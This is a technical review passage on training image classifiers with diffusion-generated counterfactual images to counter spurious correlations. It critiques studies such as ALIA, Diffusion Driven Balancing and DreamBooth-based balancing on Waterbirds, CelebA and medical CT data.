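If every training image goes through the generator, they all have the same source, so the source can't predict anything. *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha and colleagues, 2023) built a set of test images this way to measure gender bias in models such as CLIP. It used photographs from COCO, where gender correlates with the surroundings. Even with every person blacked out, a network could predict gender from these photographs with an AUC of 63.4, compared with 71.9 when the people were visible.

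For each photograph of a single person, Smith and colleagues cut out the person, had InstructPix2Pix make one male and one female version, and put each back into the original scene. Editing the whole photograph gave worse results, with many invented details. The male and female versions are both edits, even the one that keeps the person's gender, so whether an image was edited doesn't indicate gender. Sirotkin and colleagues' pairs of male and female images have the same advantage.

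However, the same generator can change some photographs more than others. Turning a man into a woman probably takes a larger change than turning him into another man. COCO has 30,541 images labeled male and 11,781 labeled female. If the edited photographs had the same proportions, 72% of the female versions would come from pictures of men, but only 28% of the male versions would come from pictures of women. Signs of heavy editing would then be more common in the female versions.

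For the birds, this could bring back the whole shortcut. Suppose an editor makes a land version and a water version of every picture, and the originals are discarded. Each group then has 1,000 edited images. But 950 of the landbirds on water were originally on land, so the editor had to replace their backgrounds, while 950 of the waterbirds on water were already on water, so their images may have changed very little. If a network can recognize heavy editing, the rule "on water and heavily edited means landbird" is right 95% of the time, as with one swapped copy per image. To avoid this, the editor would have to repaint every background from scratch, even when the original already has the requested type of background.

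Another drawback is that the classifier never trains on an untouched photograph. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that this would do little harm when the classes are as different as sparrows and ducks, but more harm when they are two kinds of sparrow. Two-stage training avoids this because it ends with real images.

### Estimating the generator's error from common examples

A different approach mixes real and generated examples but adjusts the training loss to allow for the generator's errors. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, developed it for datasets with one common and one rare class. There are too few real examples of the rare class to measure how far the generated ones differ from them, so they measure the difference on the common class:

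1. Generate extra examples of the rare class.
2. Split the real examples of the common class into two parts, and generate new examples from one part with the same method.
3. Compute the classifier's average loss on the other part, and subtract its average loss on the generated examples of the common class.
4. Add this difference to the average loss on the generated examples of the rare class.

With $\ell$ for the average loss, the estimate of the loss on real examples of the rare class is

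$$\ell(\text{generated, rare}) + \ell(\text{real, common}) - \ell(\text{generated, common}).$$

This works if the generator's errors shift the loss by about the same amount in both classes, even if the generated examples are unrealistic.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on heart ultrasound images from the EchoNet-Dynamic dataset, with severe heart dysfunction as the rare class. A network turned each image into 512 numbers, and SMOTE, a standard method, made new examples in this numerical form, rather than as images, by interpolating between existing ones of the same class. With ordinary SMOTE, the correction made no clear difference over 20 random splits of the data. When Lyu and colleagues deliberately distorted the generated examples by moving them toward their class average, the correction reduced the loss in all 20 splits at every level of distortion, by up to 0.019 from 0.582, or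 about 3%.

The experiment favored the method because both classes had the same kind of distortion. With bird images, the common examples would be landbirds on land and the rare ones landbirds on water. A generator that has seen few landbirds on water might draw them worse, or draw them more like ducks, and this would not show up in its errors on landbirds on land.

The correction could also make a source shortcut worse. Suppose a classifier labels every real example "common" and every generated one "rare". If the loss is the share of errors, this classifier's loss is 0 on generated examples of the rare class, 0 on real examples of the common class, and 1 on generated examples of the common class. The estimated loss on real examples of the rare class is therefore $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$, but the true loss is 1 because the classifier gets every one of them wrong. Training with the correction would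 reward this classifier more than training without it. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case because it requires the generator's errors to affect both classes similarly for every classifier that training could produce.

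## What accuracy on real test images shows

Most studies of generated counterfactuals evaluate the whole procedure by the classifier's accuracy on real images. That accuracy depends on the four failures, but also on the amount of training data, the training schedule and the tuning. What a score shows about the edits therefore depends on the runs it is compared with.

### ALIA's gains and a later correction

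Dunlap and colleagues compared ALIA with training on the original images alone and with four other methods. CutMix pastes patches of training images into one another, and RandAugment applies distortions such as rotations and color shifts. The third method adds images generated from text alone, and the fourth adds more real photographs. Every method added the same number of images per class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

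| Method | iWildCam | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 77.6 | 69.2 |
| RandAugment | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| Images from text alone | 75.6 | 70.6 |
| ALIA | 84.9 | 72.2 |
| More real photographs | 74.1 | 73.8 |

iWildCam is the collection of wildlife photographs, and the test images come from two camera locations that are absent from the training set. ALIA did far better there than even the additional real photographs, partly because it had information about the test. Dunlap and colleagues derived its prompts from empty background pictures taken at the test locations, while the additional photographs came from other places.

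When the same prompts were run through InstructPix2Pix, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.2%. Both editors had the same information about the test locations, so the difference must come from the edits. The likely cause is that InstructPix2Pix often damaged the animals.

The CUB result has changed since the first version of the paper, and ordinary augmentation now beats ALIA. In a notice in their code repository, Dunlap and colleagues report a bug in how they saved copies of the network during training (checkpointing) and say that they are rerunning the experiments. On a dataset of airplanes, images generated from text alone beat ALIA when the classifier was a ResNet50. They then replaced the airplane dataset with Waterbirds because the airplane dataset had various problems.

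The promised new figures aren't in the notice. They are probably in the paper's October 2023 version, the source of the table above, because that version uses Waterbirds and reports higher accuracy for RandAugment than for ALIA on CUB. This is uncertain because the same version elsewhere lists ALIA's accuracy on CUB as 72.7%, which would reduce RandAugment's lead from 0.7 points to 0.2. The CUB validation images were also the test images, so differences this small mean little.

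On Waterbirds, ALIA reached 71.4% accuracy averaged over the two classes, about 7 points higher than the other augmentation methods. Accuracy on aligned images was roughly the same for all methods, so the gain came from conflicting images, which is the expected result if the edits weakened the correlation.

In one ablation, Dunlap and colleagues edited the bird images with a generic prompt that asked only for a photo "in nature", and accuracy was 63.6%. With ALIA's prompts, which name particular settings, accuracy was 70.2% before filtering. The same editor produced both sets of images, so neither extra images nor the editor's artifacts can easily explain the 6.6-point difference.

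Additional real photographs still did better than ALIA, but the comparison was unequal because all 839 of the real photographs were conflicting. ALIA applied the same seven settings to both kinds of bird, and at most three of them show water and three show land. If each setting was equally common among the added images, only about 360 of the 839 would be conflicting even if every edit worked. ALIA could therefore do worse than real photographs even if none of the four failures occurred.

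### Repainting the bird instead of the background

*DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) keeps the background and changes the bird. A waterbird on a lake becomes a landbird on the same lake, and the label changes to match. The method needs the old background, so leaving it in the image is no longer a problem. The risk is instead a wrong label, because if the repainting fails, the image still shows a waterbird but is labeled "landbird".

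The method, Diffusion Driven Balancing, has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and select the images of each class with the lowest loss, which are mostly aligned.
2. Teach Stable Diffusion a new word for each class, using 20 to 40 example images.
3. Find the bird with a segmentation model and have Stable Diffusion repaint that area, using the new word for the other class.
4. Discard images that fail two tests based on the ordinary classifier.
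5. Continue training the classifier on the original images and the remaining generated ones, with extra weight on the generated ones.

The table's comparison of worst-group accuracy includes two methods that use no generated images, DFR and DaC. DFR retrains only a classifier's last layer, on a small set of real images with balanced groups. DaC cuts real images into the parts that matter for the class and the parts that don't, then recombines them. The MetaShift dataset contains images of cats and dogs whose surroundings correlate with the class.

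| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6 | 42.2 | 67.0 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| DaC | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | 93.0 | 85.8 | 81.2 |

The method clearly improves on ordinary training, but on Waterbirds the methods without a generator do about as well. The figures for DFR and DaC come from earlier papers. The Waterbirds test set has only 642 waterbirds on each background, so if the worst group is one of these two, its accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point.

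Yazdan Parast and colleagues report a spread of only ±0.1 points on Waterbirds, but this covers only repeated runs of the final training step. The number of example images used to learn the new word had a much larger effect. Worst-group accuracy was 90.5% with 10 examples, 89.9% with 20, 93% with 30 and 90.3% with 40. There is no obvious reason for 30 to be so much better than 20 or 40, so the difference may be mostly chance. With 20 or 40 examples, the method would have scored below DFR and DaC.

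Almost all the generated images are conflicting, so adding them is close to filling up the rare groups. As in Qraitem and colleagues' mixed training, the improvement over ordinary training rules out complete reliance on the source shortcut. It doesn't show why the shortcut mattered so little. Perhaps the artifacts were weak because most of each picture was real, or perhaps the extra weight on generated images forced the network to learn about the birds.

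### Whether removing bad images helps

The pruning in step 4 uses the same kind of biased classifier as ALIA's confidence filter, but in a different way. Suppose a waterbird in image $x$ has become a landbird in image $x'$. The first test discards $x'$ if the classifier's probability of "waterbird" is at least as high as its average for waterbirds in the training set. The second test adds up, over the pixels $k$ in the repainted area $M$,

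$$\rho = \sum_{k \in M} (x'_k - x_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{\text{new}}\big(x + \alpha(x' - x)\big)}{\partial x'_k}\, d\alpha,$$

where $f_{\text{new}}$ is the classifier's score for the new class, here "landbird". The test discards the image if $\rho$ is below a threshold.

Summed over the whole image, this quantity equals the change in the score, $f_{\text{new}}(x') - f_{\text{new}}(x)$. If nothing outside the repainted area changed, $\rho$ would equal that change. Both tests therefore measure whether the classifier's score responds to the new bird. If the classifier used only the background, its score would not change, and the tests would discard perfect images. They would keep those images if the classifier used the bird a little. Unlike ALIA's filter, the tests don't penalize an image because the classifier confidently recognizes the new class.

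Pruning removed 38% of the generated Waterbirds images and raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0%. On CelebA, pruning raised worst-group accuracy from 81.7% to 85.8%. On MetaShift, Yazdan Parast and colleagues discarded 75% of the dog images edited to show cats, mostly because the dogs were too small to repaint or not visible, but the gain was only 0.6 points. Either the many wrong labels had done little harm, or pruning also removed a lot of useful images, which would have offset the benefit of removing mislabeled ones.

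A different selection method gave equally mixed results. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, used CLIP to rank generated images and kept the top 75%. One score measures how well an image matches the class name. The other measures how typical it looks, by comparing it with the average of the real images in its group. These are the worst-group accuracies:

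| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 |
| Match with the class name | 87.0 | 83.8 | 72.7 |
| Typical of the group | 84.7 | 83.3 | 68.8 |
| Both scores combined | 88.1 | 84.1 | 76.0 |

Choosing typical-looking images helped on CelebA, made no difference on Waterbirds and hurt on UTKFace. Typical images are less likely to be wrong, but a training set of them has less variety.

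Combining both scores was best on all three datasets, though the advantage may be smaller than it looks. Keeping every generated Waterbirds image also gave 88.1%. Discarding a random quarter should therefore lower accuracy very little, especially since cutting the generated images from 20,000 to 5,000 lowered it by only 1 point. The 84.9% for random selection is probably low by chance, and the 3-point benefit of selection on Waterbirds may also be due to chance.

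### Training a generator on each group

For that study, Basu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion separately on each group, such as waterbirds on land, to generate images. One version, DreamBooth, learns a special word for the look of a group. Another, clustered DreamBooth, first divides the group into clusters of similar-looking images and trains a generator on each. Basu and colleagues used Qraitem and colleagues' two-stage training, but updated only the classifier's last layer in the second stage.

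The table shows worst-group accuracy on the original datasets and on versions in which 99.9% of the training images are aligned. In UTKFace, the spurious feature is again age.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 31.0 |
| Group-DRO | 91.4 | 23.5 | 88.9 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 30.5 |
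| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 74.6 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 60.5 |

On all three original datasets, Group-DRO did better than every generator without using any generated images. When 99.9% of training images followed the spurious correlation, its accuracy collapsed because it had almost no conflicting images to give more weight to (about five in a dataset the size of Waterbirds). Generated images are therefore most useful when there are almost no real conflicting images.

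That is also when a generator has the fewest examples to learn from. Basu and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning on aligned images and prompting for the missing combination. For a waterbird on land, they used the generator fine-tuned on waterbirds on water, emphasized "land" in the prompt and put "water" in a negative prompt, which lists what the image should not show. This method relies on Stable Diffusion's original training for the new background.

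Fine-tuning on real waterbirds on land could correct two problems with unmodified Stable Diffusion, and it is hard to tell which correction helped on Waterbirds. When prompted for waterbirds on land, the unmodified model put water in more than half of the example images, even with "water" in the negative prompt. Its images also look like natural photographs, while the Waterbirds images are collages. The results at 99.9% suggest that matching the look of the dataset matters a good deal, since those generators were trained on too few waterbirds on land to learn the combination.

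The UTKFace results are clearer. At 99.9%, clustered DreamBooth had its lowest accuracy on girls, whose pictures came from a generator trained on boys. Accuracy by group showed which pictures to check, but Basu and colleagues had to look at them to find out what was wrong with them. Some showed boys, which is class corruption because gender is the class here. Others were black and white or looked nothing like the dataset.

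The study also provides the strongest evidence from real-image accuracy that classifiers learn a source shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracy for different ways of using clustered DreamBooth images.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 63.7 | 47.8 | 74.3 |
| Generated images only | 87.4 | 83.9 | 66.9 |
| Real images plus a balanced generated set | 77.9 | 48.3 | 74.8 |
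| Real and generated images, balanced in total | 79.1 | 46.7 | 70.4 |
| Generated images first, then real ones | 88.1 | 84.1 | 76.0 |

On CelebA, a classifier trained only on generated images reached 83.9% accuracy on the worst group of real images, so those images taught it to recognize hair color in real photographs. Mixing them with real photographs removed the entire benefit, even when gender and hair color were independent in the mixture as a whole. A source shortcut, in which the classifier relies on whether an image is real or generated, would explain this loss. Basu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of image differ too much, but that alone doesn't explain the loss, because the difference did no such harm when the classifier trained only on generated images.

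On Waterbirds, mixing removed less than half of the gain, so the classifier probably relied only partly on the source. The evidence is indirect because the two-stage runs also froze most of the network in the second stage, which kept the classifier from relearning the bias. Passing real test photographs of blond men through the generator would be a more direct test.

### Changing gender without changing hair color

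An edit to the gender of a CelebA face can easily change the hair color too, because most blond people in the dataset are women. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, try to separate the two with a *disentangled diffusion autoencoder*. CLIP converts a face into a vector $z$, and the method uses attribute labels to find perpendicular directions $v_k$ in the space of these vectors, such as one for gender and one for blond hair. If $c_k$ is the face's position along direction $k$, an edit moves it to a new position $c'_k$:

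$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

The new position is the highest or lowest value among validation images. A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into a picture. Because the directions are perpendicular, the edit doesn't change the vector's position along the hair direction, but the hair in the picture may still change.

A teacher therefore checks the edits that change the classifier's prediction. If the hair color really changed, the teacher discards the image. If only something else changed, such as gender, the image goes into the training set with its original label. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another classifier, trained on data without the planted correlation. Someone who already had such a classifier could use it instead, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to a practical test.

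Bender and colleagues report *Gain*, the share of the remaining error that the correction removes. With $A$ for the average accuracy over the groups in percent,

$$\text{Gain} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{100 - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

They trained a classifier on CelebA images, 98% of which had the spurious attribute aligned with the label, and tested it on 1,000 real images with balanced groups. The Gain was 35.5 with their method and 23.4 with SCE, the best of the other methods. It was 5.0 with DAE, an older diffusion autoencoder that tends to change hair, gender and makeup together. But DAE's result varied by ±13.8 between runs, and DAE also differs from their method in its encoder and in how far it moves each image, so the gap between the two doesn't isolate the effect of separating the attributes.

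Changing the teacher comes closer to isolating the effect of entanglement. When the teacher judged each direction once instead of checking every image, the Gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9 in otherwise identical runs. Bender and colleagues attribute this to directions that are not cleanly separated. If some edits along the gender direction also changed the hair, a single judgment would either let those edits into the training set with the wrong label or exclude the good edits along with them. By this estimate, the remaining entanglement reduces the benefit by about a third.

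It is less clear whether the method beats those that need no generated images. An earlier version, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), raised average group accuracy on the hair-color task from 74.3% to 78.3%. DFR reached 77.5%, and the 0.8-point difference is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.3 points with 1,000 test images. The later version improved the edits, but it compares the method with Group-DRO and DFR on two other datasets. Its hair-color experiments include one method that adds no images, which removes the gender direction from CLIP's vectors and retrains a simple classifier on them. This method had a Gain of 22.6, while the same kind of classifier trained on the edited faces had a Gain of 70.6.

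Gain uses average accuracy across groups, so it could rise even if accuracy on blond men fell. Bender and colleagues consider it more informative than the usual measures of counterfactual quality, because training a classifier on edits that change its prediction without changing anything meaningful would not improve it. But they also call Gain "coarse and teacher-dependent".

### Balanced sets of medical scans

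Medical datasets often have few images of some age groups, which makes classifiers less reliable for those patients. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on chest CT scans to generate slices for a given sex, age group and COVID-19 status. They generated 2,000 slices for each of the 20 combinations, or 40,000 slices, and used them to train COVID-19 classifiers.

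The table shows the mean Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over ten subgroups defined by sex and age, and the MCC of the worst subgroup. MCC is the correlation between predicted and true labels. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

| Training data | Mean MCC | Worst-subgroup MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| Balanced subset of the real slices | 0.728 | 0.204 |
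| 40,000 real and 40,000 generated slices | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| All real and 40,000 generated slices | 0.852 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 generated slices, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

When Ibrahim and colleagues mixed the generated slices with only 500 real ones, performance was much worse than with the full real dataset of 58,499 slices. Mean performance exceeded that of the full real dataset only when the mixture included about 20,000 real slices. They conclude that adding generated slices to a small real dataset does harm. However, none of their 22 training schemes used 500 real slices alone, so the results don't show whether those 500 would have done better without the generated ones.

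The poor result with 500 real slices probably has little to do with a source shortcut. Generated slices made up 98.8% of that mixture, so the real ones had little influence on training. Training on almost the same data in two stages raised the worst-subgroup score to 0.52, the highest in the study. The generated slices were evidently useful when the classifier could adapt to real scans in a separate stage.

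Balancing the ages probably does not explain the gain. A separate predictor detected the requested sex in about 85% of the generated slices but the requested age group in only 33% to 37%, where guessing among five groups would give 20%. Age may be hard to recognize in a lung scan, however. Still, pretraining on the balanced slices beat pretraining on slices with the same demographics as the real data by about 0.12 in mean MCC. The balanced set also had equal numbers of healthy and infected patients in every subgroup, which could account for some of this difference.

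More seriously, Ibrahim and colleagues' description suggests that they tested the classifiers on the same partition of 62,829 real slices that they used to train the generator. If so, the generated slices could carry information about the test patients into the classifiers' training. Even with separate test patients, the comparison would be uneven, because the generator was trained on real slices that were not used to train the classifiers given only real data. Ibrahim and colleagues leave those slices out when they claim that the two-stage method needs 100 times less real data.

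### What a fair comparison needs

A convincing study would add the same number of images in every run, and it would also report how many of them are conflicting. ALIA's comparison with real photographs shows why the total is not enough. In the round-number bird example, with 1,900 aligned and 100 conflicting images, researchers could compare the following additions of 1,800 images:

| Added images | What a comparison with the edited images would show |
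|---|---|
| Repeats of the 100 real conflicting images | Whether the generator adds anything beyond giving rare images more weight |
| Real birds pasted onto real backgrounds | Whether the images need to come from a generator |
| Copies of random originals that pass through the generator but keep their backgrounds | Whether changing the background matters, apart from extra images and artifacts |

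The copies in the last row should include both aligned and conflicting images in their original proportions. Copying only aligned images would strengthen the correlation and make the edited images look more effective than they are. ALIA's run with a generic prompt is the closest to this control, but its prompt allowed the editor to change the background.

The control also doesn't rule out a source shortcut. The edited images fill the rare groups, so they make the source useful for predicting the class, while the copies don't. If the edited images did no better than the copies, the edits might have failed, or the classifier might have treated generated images separately. Telling which happened requires one of the direct tests described earlier.

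A method that uses generated images should be compared with methods that don't use them but have access to the same labels. The generators of Basu and colleagues need a group label for every training image, so Group-DRO, which needs the same labels, is a fair comparison. ALIA needs no group labels, so comparing it with Group-DRO would put it at a disadvantage.

Accuracy for each group can help narrow down the cause of a disappointing score. If the editor turned landbirds into waterbirds when it added a lake, accuracy should fall for real waterbirds on water. If old backgrounds remained, the aligned groups should stay accurate and the conflicting groups should improve only a little. A source shortcut would produce the same pattern as leftover backgrounds, so group accuracy can't distinguish between them.

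The groups also have to be large enough that a single image has little effect on the average. Bender and colleagues corrected a classifier that used railroad tracks to tell freight cars from passenger cars. Average accuracy over the four groups rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6. But the test set had only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the original classifier had misclassified one of each. Getting that freight car right would raise the average by 0.9 points, and getting the passenger car right would raise it by 1.5, so either one alone would exceed the reported improvement of 0.8 points.
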